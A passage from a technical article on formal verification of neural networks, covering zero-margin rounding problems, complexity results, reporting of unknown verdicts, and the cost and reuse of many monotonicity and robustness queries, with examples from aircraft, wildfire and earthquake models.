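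Those problems tested global robustness, which requires any two nearby inputs to have similar outputs. The approach should also suit monotonicity, where some of the signs are known in advance. If one input rises by d, the weighted sum at each first-layer unit changes by d times its weight on that input, so the difference has the same sign as the weight.

SABRE is still incomplete, because fixing the sign of a difference doesn't determine which units are on. In the rising network, 2·ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 1.5), the difference at each unit lies between 0 and d, so the output difference lies between −d and 2d. This is d times the slope interval [−1, 2] from the first section. The verifier no longer loses information between the copies, but the bounds within each copy stay loose until the input range is cut at x = 1.

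### A margin of exactly zero

As the bearing-life section showed, m can't be above 0 when the permitted shifts include zero. A proof then needs L to be exactly 0, and a tiny rounding error can prevent this.

The function f(x) = x + 0.7 always rises. Its exact output at the reference point x₀ = 0.1 is 0.8, but standard 64-bit arithmetic gives 0.7999999999999999. If the query requires f(x) ≥ 0.8, the computed output at x₀ violates it. A tool that accepts this run as a counterexample returns invalid. A tool that widens its bounds to allow for rounding gets an L slightly below 0 and returns unknown. Splitting the range doesn't help, because one part always contains x₀.

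The wildfire intensity queries have no margin at s = 1, yet none came back unknown. The *veriFIRE* team computes the score at the original intensity beforehand and uses it as a constant in the query. If that constant is slightly higher than the score the verifier computes at s = 1, the original image counts as a counterexample. Some of the 877 invalid verdicts could have arisen this way. Re-running the counterexamples and recording how far each score fell would reveal any such cases.

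The usual remedy is to allow a tolerance τ, which changes the requirement to f(x) ≥ f(x₀) − τ. The tolerance should be larger than the rounding error but too small to matter in use. In 32-bit arithmetic, an estimate just under 500 hours can change only in steps of about 0.00003 hours, or 0.1 seconds. A tolerance of one minute is more than 500 times that step and would hardly affect maintenance planning.

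A tolerance also permits small violations. With a tolerance of 0.02, the narrow-dip network passes because it falls by 0.01, but the dipping network still fails because it falls by 0.5. Vidot's margin ε has the same effect in the braking-distance analysis.

Tolerances add up when a proof combines many short steps. The first section derived global monotonicity from small shifts at every reference point. If each step may move the estimate one minute in the wrong direction, 60 steps could move it an hour. A pairwise property avoids this by using a single tolerance for the whole shift.

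Starting the shifts above zero also creates a margin if the output rises quickly enough, but it leaves the smallest shifts unchecked. Engineers can check those separately by proving that the slope near the reference point is never negative.

Another option is to verify the exact finite-precision arithmetic of the deployed network, so that the proof needs no allowance for rounding. But this problem is harder in theory. According to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), verifying such networks against specifications written in terms of individual bits is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

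### Unsupported operations and smooth activations

If a tool doesn't support an operation in the network, it can't compute a bound. The best remedy is an exact rewrite. For example, engineers can rewrite max-pooling with the identity max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), or drop a final sigmoid, as in the wildfire detector. The verifier can also process a trained approximation of the operation, like the one the wildfire team used for blur, but the proof then applies to the approximation.

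Another tool may support an operation that the first one doesn't. Kaulen and colleagues list sigmoid, softmax and floor among the functions PyRAT supports, and tanh and trigonometric functions among those α,β-CROWN supports. However, PyRAT's developers claim completeness only for ReLU networks.

For smooth functions, bounds get tighter as the verifier splits the range into smaller parts, but they may never be exact. Suppose the error on a part of width w is at most w². If the true margin is 0.0001, parts of width 0.01 are small enough for a proof, and a range of length 2 needs 200 of them. If the margin is 0, this error limit can't guarantee a proof at any width. Allowing a small tolerance can therefore let the verifier finish a search that would otherwise never end.

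### What the complexity results say

Even without rounding errors or unsupported operations, no known algorithm decides monotonicity quickly for every ReLU network. Wurm's proof from September 2026, outlined in the first section, starts with a logical formula that has n true-or-false variables and m clauses. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "a is true" or "b is false", at least one of which must hold. The proof turns this formula into a network g that is 0 everywhere exactly when the formula has no solution.

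Wurm builds g as follows:

1. Each variable becomes an input z. ReLUs turn it into two numbers between 0 and 1, one for "true" and one for "false". The first is positive only when z is above 0.5 and the second only when z is below 0.5.
2. Each clause adds the numbers for its three conditions and caps the sum at 1.
3. The network adds the values of all m clauses, subtracts m − 1 and applies a ReLU. The result, g, is positive only if every clause contributes.

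An input of 0.5 can't satisfy a clause by being half true and half false, because both of its numbers are 0. So if the formula has no solution, g is 0 everywhere.

For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network for g needs 4n + 2m + 2 units. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, that is 1,202 units, far fewer than the 39,552 hidden values in the wildfire detector. A network's size therefore isn't a reliable guide to how hard it is to verify.

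Deciding monotonicity is co-NP-complete, which means that violations have short certificates and that every other problem with this feature can be translated into it. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) describes such a certificate. For monotonicity, it records which units are on for each input in a violating pair. Once these are fixed, a computer can find such a pair in polynomial time by solving linear inequalities.

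Certifying robustness is co-NP-complete, like certifying monotonicity, so a computer can translate either problem into the other in polynomial time. Wurm concludes that the same solvers apply to both, but stresses that the two requirements are different, since a network can meet either one without meeting the other.

The 2025 paper had already proved co-NP-completeness for a broader class of monotonicity rules. These rules use a matrix A and require the output at y to be at least the output at x whenever Ax ≤ Ay. Each row of A defines a weighted sum of inputs. For example, a rule might require that braking distance not fall when the combined weight of fuel and cargo rises. Two rows with opposite signs can hold another input constant, so ordinary monotonicity in one input is a special case. With the other inputs fixed, a rule about a sum also requires two combinations of fuel and cargo with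 the same total weight to give the same output, because the rule applies in both directions.

Monotonicity is even harder to check for networks with sigmoid units. Wurm shows that this problem is ∀ℝ-hard, which means it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class ∀ℝ ("for all reals"). The class contains the problems that a computer can translate, in polynomial time, into the question of whether a statement about polynomials, such as x² + y² ≥ 2xy, is true for all real numbers. A counterexample may involve irrational numbers. For instance, x² ≠ 2 is false only at √2 and −√2. A list of active units and a set of linear inequalities can't capture such numbers in general.

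For deep sigmoid networks, there may be no algorithm that always finishes. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* reports that verification is decidable for networks with one hidden layer, which means some algorithm always reaches an answer. For deeper networks, the known result depends on whether the theory of real numbers with the exponential function is decidable.

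These results describe the worst case over all networks, so they don't predict how long it will take to verify one trained network. α,β-CROWN, for example, decided every wildfire intensity query in less than five minutes. A tool can also return unknown on an easy network because of rounding, an unsupported operation or poor bounds, so an unknown verdict doesn't show that a query is inherently hard.

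The hard cases don't depend only on carefully chosen weights. Wurm describes a result by Soltanalian about networks whose weights and biases have small random errors. Under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial average running time on all such networks.

### Reporting unknown verdicts

A pass rate can be misleading if it leaves unknown verdicts out of the total. The blur queries, for example, produced 548 valid verdicts, 212 invalid ones and 1,251 time-outs.

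| Treatment of time-outs | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 548 / 760 | 72% |
| Counted as failures | 548 / 2,011 | 27% |
| Counted as passes | 1,799 / 2,011 | 89% |

The true pass rate could be anywhere from 27% to 89%. The 72% figure would be a fair estimate only if the undecided queries had the same mix of true and false properties as the decided ones.

That figure also depends on the time limit. Most invalid verdicts probably came within minutes, while valid ones usually took hours, so a ten-minute limit would have removed many more passes than failures. The pass rate among decided queries would then have been lower for the same network.

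A tool that proves properties but finds no violations can make a network look perfect. In the July 2026 results that Ladner and colleagues report, CORA proved 45 of the 62 bearing-life properties and left 17 undecided. Excluding the undecided properties gives a pass rate of 100%, but other tools found counterexamples to all 17, so the correct rate was 73%.

A useful report gives the number of valid, invalid and unknown verdicts, lists time-outs and errors separately, and states the tool, hardware, time limit and any tolerance. For unknown queries, the last values of L and S show how close the tool came to a proof or a violation.

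### What to do about an unknown verdict

A longer run makes sense if L is still rising or the number of open parts is falling. Many of the blur queries could be good candidates, since valid verdicts often took hours. If L has stopped rising, engineers should look for another cause before adding time.

Splitting the input range can produce a useful partial result even if some parts stay undecided. Engineers can use the proved parts and concentrate on the rest, as in Vidot's braking-distance analysis. For pairwise properties, the verifier should also track the difference between the two copies of the network. Otherwise, pairs of inputs within the same part may stay undecided no matter how finely the verifier splits the range.

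Adding a tolerance is the right fix when the only obstacle is a margin of zero. Engineers should base its size on what the application needs, and set it before running the verifier. If they keep increasing it until the network passes, passing is little evidence of whether the original requirement was reasonable.

Retraining changes the network, so every earlier verdict must be rechecked. An unknown verdict also provides no counterexample to add to the training data. The wildfire team suggests that unresolved queries can help locate weak areas of the model, but the queries may be unresolved only because the bounds are weak. The team plans to investigate which features of the images and the network prevent a proof. If the problem is a small or zero margin, training with a penalty that pushes slopes above zero could make both the network and its proof more reliable.

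Restricting a network's use doesn't require changing the network. Vidot points out that certification covers the safety of the whole system, so an aircraft may use a network with unsafe regions if another function prevents or limits the harm. An undecided region needs the same protection as one with a known violation, so the runtime monitor suggested for the braking-distance network should switch to its fallback in both kinds of region.

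This approach is harder to apply to the wildfire detector. Each blur query uses one recorded background, and a new image will almost never match it exactly, so a monitor can't look up the verdict. The team could instead narrow the permitted range of blur or intensity and run the queries again. It already uses time-outs to decide when to refine these ranges. But a proof for a narrower range of blur is useful only if the aircraft's sensors stay within that range.

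## How the cost grows with the number of properties

The total time is the number of queries multiplied by the average time per query. Checking more inputs or features adds queries, as does running queries again on narrower ranges. Extra test points don't make individual queries harder, but a wider range or a larger network does, even though the number of queries stays the same.

### Counting the queries

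For local checks, the count is a simple product:

queries = test points × input features × shift sizes.

Suppose engineers check a regressor at 100 test points and shift each of 20 features by up to 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. That makes 100 × 20 × 4 = 8,000 queries. If the verifier handles each query separately, the total time grows linearly with the number of queries, so twice as many test points take about twice as long.

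When the whole input space is cut into cells, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing each of five inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 cells, and a sixth input raises that to a million. At 0.04 seconds each, about the average for Vidot's solver on the braking-distance network, 100,000 cells take a little over an hour to check, but the 10 billion cells of a ten-input network would take almost 13 years.

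*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* avoids this growth by checking only at test points, so the number of queries depends on the size of the test set, not on the number of possible windows. Neither Cofer's slides nor EASA's public summary gives run times, so it is less clear how those grew.

### A few slow queries can take most of the time

Suppose the verifier decides 95% of the 8,000 queries in 5 seconds each, and the other 5% reach a limit of 300 seconds.

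| Queries | Number | Time each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided | 7,600 | 5 s | 10.6 hours |
| Undecided | 400 | 300 s | 33.3 hours |
| All | 8,000 | | 43.9 hours |

The undecided queries take 76% of the time and produce no verdicts. In this example, a 60-second limit would produce the same verdicts in 17 hours, while a one-hour limit could take up to 411 hours. Real run times vary more, so a shorter limit usually loses some verdicts. Engineers can start with a short limit, check how many queries remain undecided, and extend the limit only for those.

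The wildfire detector's blur queries followed the same pattern. If each of the 1,251 time-outs used its full four hours, the whole set took about 6,200 hours of GPU time, 80% of it on time-outs. The intensity queries all finished and took about 126 processor hours for the same number of verdicts.

VNN-COMP caps the combined time limits of a benchmark's queries at six hours, which rules out such totals, so proposers must choose between many short queries and a few long ones. Among the 2025 benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues describe, safeNLP has 1,080 queries of 20 seconds each, and ACAS Xu has 186 of 116 seconds. With 8,000 queries, the limit would be 2.7 seconds per query, too short for even the quick queries in the example. A competition benchmark is therefore more like a sample of a real verification task than a complete one.

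Competition times also leave out start-up time, which adds up over thousands of queries. The organisers run each tool on tiny networks, take the shortest time as its start-up overhead, and adjust the time limits to allow for it. With the 2025 figures, restarting the tool for each of 8,000 queries would add 2 hours for nnenum and almost 32 hours for NNV. Loading the tool and the network once, then passing in the queries one after another, avoids nearly all of this overhead.

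### What a cheap first step saves

A quick method can settle some queries before a slower, complete one starts. If the quick method takes *a* seconds per query and settles a fraction *p* of the queries, each of which would have taken the complete method *b* seconds, it saves time overall when *p* × *b* is greater than *a*.

The value of b matters as much as p. Here are three possible first steps for the 8,000 queries, which take 43.9 hours without one:

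| First step | Its own cost | Later time removed | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s per query, settles 6,400 quick queries | 0.2 hours | 8.9 hours | 35.2 hours |
| 0.1 s per query, settles 200 slow queries | 0.2 hours | 16.7 hours | 27.4 hours |
| 2 s per query, settles 2,400 quick queries | 4.4 hours | 3.3 hours | 45.0 hours |

Settling 200 slow queries saves almost twice as much time as settling 6,400 quick ones. The last method settles 30% of the queries but makes the whole run longer, because the complete verifier could have decided those queries in less time. Engineers therefore can't tell from the success rate alone whether a first step saves time, but they can find out by running both methods on a small random sample of the queries.

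### The Airbus study of surrogate stability

Airbus engineers measured these savings in 2024 on surrogate networks that predict stresses in an aircraft structure. Ducoffe and colleagues checked stability at 1,000 test points. When each load varied by up to 5%, a predicted stress above 10 in magnitude was allowed to change by at most 5%, and a smaller one by at most 1. Airbus had previously checked this by random sampling, which was slow and left gaps.

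The new procedure has three steps:

1. An adversarial attack follows the slope of the network's output to search for a violation. It tries to push each of the 81 stresses too high and too low.
2. If the attack fails, CROWN, a linear bound propagation method, tries to prove stability.
3. If the bounds are too loose, a MILP solver decides the query exactly, with a limit of 300 seconds.

The solver needs only one query per test point, which searches for a permitted input that violates the property by breaking at least one of its 162 limits. Checking each limit separately would have taken 162 times as many queries.

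The table gives results for two networks of the same size, one trained for 2 epochs (passes through the training data) and the other for 500.

| Methods used | Decided, 2 epochs | Time | Decided, 500 epochs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 442 | 10.7 s | 448 | 11.5 s |
| CROWN | 554 | 3.3 s | 529 | 3.4 s |
| MILP | 1,000 | 267 s | 1,000 | 1,091 s |
| Attack, then MILP | 1,000 | 19.8 s | 1,000 | 580 s |
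| CROWN, then MILP | 1,000 | 267 s | 1,000 | 827 s |
| All three | 1,000 | 16.6 s | 1,000 | 320 s |

On the 2-epoch network, CROWN proved more than half of the points stable but did not measurably reduce the MILP verifier's running time. The verifier begins with its own bound calculation, which already proves almost all of those points stable. It spent nearly all of its 267 seconds searching for counterexamples at the 442 unstable points. The attack found a counterexample for each of these points in under 11 seconds.

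CROWN was more useful on the 500-epoch network, where it cut the time from 580 to 320 seconds, but the last 23 points still took 307 of those seconds, or 96%. MILP alone took four times as long as on the 2-epoch network, although the two networks have the same number of units.

Ducoffe and colleagues did not time a run with CROWN before the attack, but their figures suggest that this order would have been slightly faster. On the 2-epoch network, CROWN settled about 170 points per second and the attack about 40. If the attack takes equally long on every point, running CROWN first would reduce the total time from 16.6 seconds to about 12. On the 500-epoch network, it would save only about 4 of the 320 seconds, because the exact step takes most of the time.

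The savings may shrink as the networks improve. Ducoffe and colleagues are training more stable versions and expect verification to take longer, because counterexamples will be harder to find. Their study doesn't cover monotonicity. CROWN would probably settle fewer points for that property, because there is often no margin for loose bounds. Airbus has released the procedure as the open-source software AIROBAS, so engineers could measure the difference by replacing the stability property with a monotonicity one.

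### Letting one verdict settle several queries

Many of the 8,000 queries overlap. If the output never moves in the wrong direction for any shift of up to 20%, the same is true for shifts of up to 15%, 10% and 5%. Running the largest shift first therefore reduces 8,000 queries to 2,000 if all of them are valid. A counterexample can also settle several queries. One that shifts the feature by 7% refutes the property for limits of 10%, 15% and 20%, so only the 5% query remains.

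Engineers can also let all 20 features shift together. A valid verdict then covers every feature and every shift size at that test point, so 100 queries could replace all 8,000. But each query now has 20 free inputs instead of one and is much more likely to time out. An invalid verdict also does not settle the single-feature queries, because the counterexample may depend on moving several features at once. With a short time limit, a joint query that fails wastes little time.

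Running queries in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the total work. The 44 hours of work in the example would take about 41 minutes if spread evenly over 64 processors. Memory can limit how many queries run at once. The wildfire team gave each query 64 gigabytes, so running 64 such queries together would need about 4 terabytes.

Batching uses the hardware more efficiently. All the queries concern the same network, so a graphics processor can multiply the same weights by the bounds of many queries in one operation. CORA and α,β-CROWN already process the subproblems of one query this way. The gain is largest for the first bounds, when every query needs the same calculation, and shrinks as some queries finish while others need thousands of splits.

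### Reusing part of a proof

Queries can share some of the work even when answering one doesn't answer another. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced a method based on templates. A template is a set of values at one hidden layer for which the verifier has already proved that the output is acceptable. For a new query, the verifier computes bounds only up to that layer. If those bounds fit inside the template, the property holds and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

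Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for when this is worthwhile. If every layer takes equally long, the running time as a fraction of the time without templates is

1 + overhead − ρ(L − k)/L,

where L is the number of layers, k is the layer with the template and ρ is the share of queries that fit inside it. The overhead is the cost of building and searching the templates. Take a seven-layer network with a template at layer 2 and an overhead of 5%. If 60% of queries fit, the running time falls to 62% of the original. If none fit, it rises to 105%.

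Whether queries fit in one template depends on which ReLUs they leave undecided, that is, which could be on or off. A template that contains a query must leave at least the same ReLUs undecided. If the queries leave different ReLUs undecided, a template that covers them all has many undecided ReLUs, and its bounds may be too loose for a proof.

Das and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, with up to 75,000 queries for each image. Templates at fixed layers made verification up to 1.91 times as fast on some networks but slowed it by up to 14% on others. Their tool, FastCert, runs 200 sample queries to determine where to put templates, or whether to use any. It made verification up to 2.10 times as fast, and when templates didn't help, it slowed verification by only 1.6% on average.

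All of these queries concerned robustness, and monotonicity would need a different kind of template. A robustness template usually starts from the largest region around the original input x₀ that the verifier can prove safe. For an output that should rise, safe means f(x) ≥ f(x₀). A region around x₀ also contains lower inputs, where a rising network correctly gives lower outputs, so the proof fails immediately. A monotonicity template would have to start from the permitted shifts alone. It could then be reused for other features and shift sizes at the same test point, because those queries all compare the output with the same f(x₀). It could also be reused for another test point with a lower reference output, because a proof that the output is at least 0.8 also shows that it is at least 0.7.

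Even a good template would help only with the quick queries in the 8,000-query example, because FastCert speeds up an incomplete verifier, not the long searches that end in a time-out. Halving the time for all 7,600 quick queries would reduce the total from 43.9 to 38.6 hours.

### Passing on what a failed search has learned

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that reuses results from branch and bound, the slow part of the work. The verifier records each conflict, which is a combination of on and off units that it has ruled out. In the rising network, for example, the first unit can't be off while the second is on. Once the verifier has proved this for x between 0 and 2, it can reuse the result for any range within that one.

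The general condition for reusing conflicts is that the new query must refine the old one, meaning that its permitted inputs and violating outputs both lie within those of the old query. Both parts are necessary because a conflict may depend on the output condition as well as the inputs. Conflicts from a search that timed out are also valid, so the time spent on an undecided query is not entirely wasted.

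Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou and tested it on three tasks. In one, the verifier checked a series of larger and smaller ranges around an image to find how far the image could change before its class did. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.

The gain was larger when the verifier split input ranges. The 491 queries came from a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. Each query started with a 5-second time limit. If it timed out, the verifier cut its input range in half, passed the conflicts on to both halves and raised the time limit by 50%. This reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. The gain was small in the third task, which was to find a small set of pixels that guarantees an image's class. The average set shrank from 849 to 844 pixels.

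None of the three tasks was a monotonicity check, but monotonicity queries often meet the refinement condition. At a given test point, a query with a 10% limit refines the query with a 20% limit, and every single-feature query refines the joint one. If the joint query times out, the verifier can therefore reuse its conflicts in the single-feature queries. Cutting the input space into smaller cells also produces refinements. Queries at different test points usually don't qualify, since their ranges are not nested and their reference outputs differ.

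After retraining, conflicts can't simply be reused, because a conflict for the old weights may not hold for the new ones. Running the full 8,000 queries after each of ten rounds of retraining would take 18 days at the rate in the example. Elsaleh and colleagues point to other methods, including one from 2025, that carry information over to a modified network. A simpler way to save time is to keep the old counterexamples and run them through the new network first. This takes almost no time, and each one that still violates the property settles its query.

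### When a hundred checks are faster than one

Running more queries doesn't always take more time. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) replaced one slow monotonicity check with a hundred fast ones. The models predict whether the ground will spread sideways in an earthquake, using data from 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand. Monotonicity here means that stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk.

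The model in this test is a tree ensemble, not a neural network. Each of its 100 decision trees applies up to five yes-or-no conditions to a site, such as whether the shaking exceeds a certain strength, and assigns the site a number based on the results. The risk score is the sum of the 100 numbers. Kumar first compared two copies of the whole ensemble in a single query, which took 480 seconds. He then checked each tree separately, which took 0.6 seconds in total. Both methods proved that the model was monotone.

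The separate checks are enough because the score is the sum of the trees' numbers. If no tree's number falls when the shaking rises from p to p′ and everything else stays the same, the sum doesn't fall either. A single tree is easy to check because it has at most 32 possible results. The combined query is much harder because the solver has to handle the combinations of results that all 100 trees can produce together.

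This shortcut can prove monotonicity but can't refute it. For example, if one tree lowers the score by 1 at a certain strength of shaking and another raises it by 2 at the same point, the total rises even though the first tree fails its check. Kumar's proof worked because he had trained the ensemble with a constraint that makes every tree monotone. That constraint reduced accuracy from 82.5% to 69.3%. Without it, the model was not monotone: the solver found a site where stronger shaking lowered the score.

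Neural networks also end in a sum, but checking its terms separately is much less useful. The rising network has two terms, 2·ReLU(x − 1) and −ReLU(x − 1.5). The second term falls as x grows past 1.5, so it fails the check even though the network is monotone. Ordinary training produces many such terms, because networks rely on units that partly cancel each other.

Depth causes a second problem. Each tree in a tree ensemble is small and reads the inputs directly, but each term of a deep network's final sum depends on the earlier layers, so checking one term can be almost as hard as checking the whole network. Splitting the network by layers instead leads to the block check of Liu and colleagues, which also rejects some monotone networks.

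The additive proof does work for neural networks that are separate until the final sum. If a regressor averages the outputs of ten independently trained networks, engineers can check each one on its own. If all ten are monotone, so is the average, and no query has to include more than one network and its copy.
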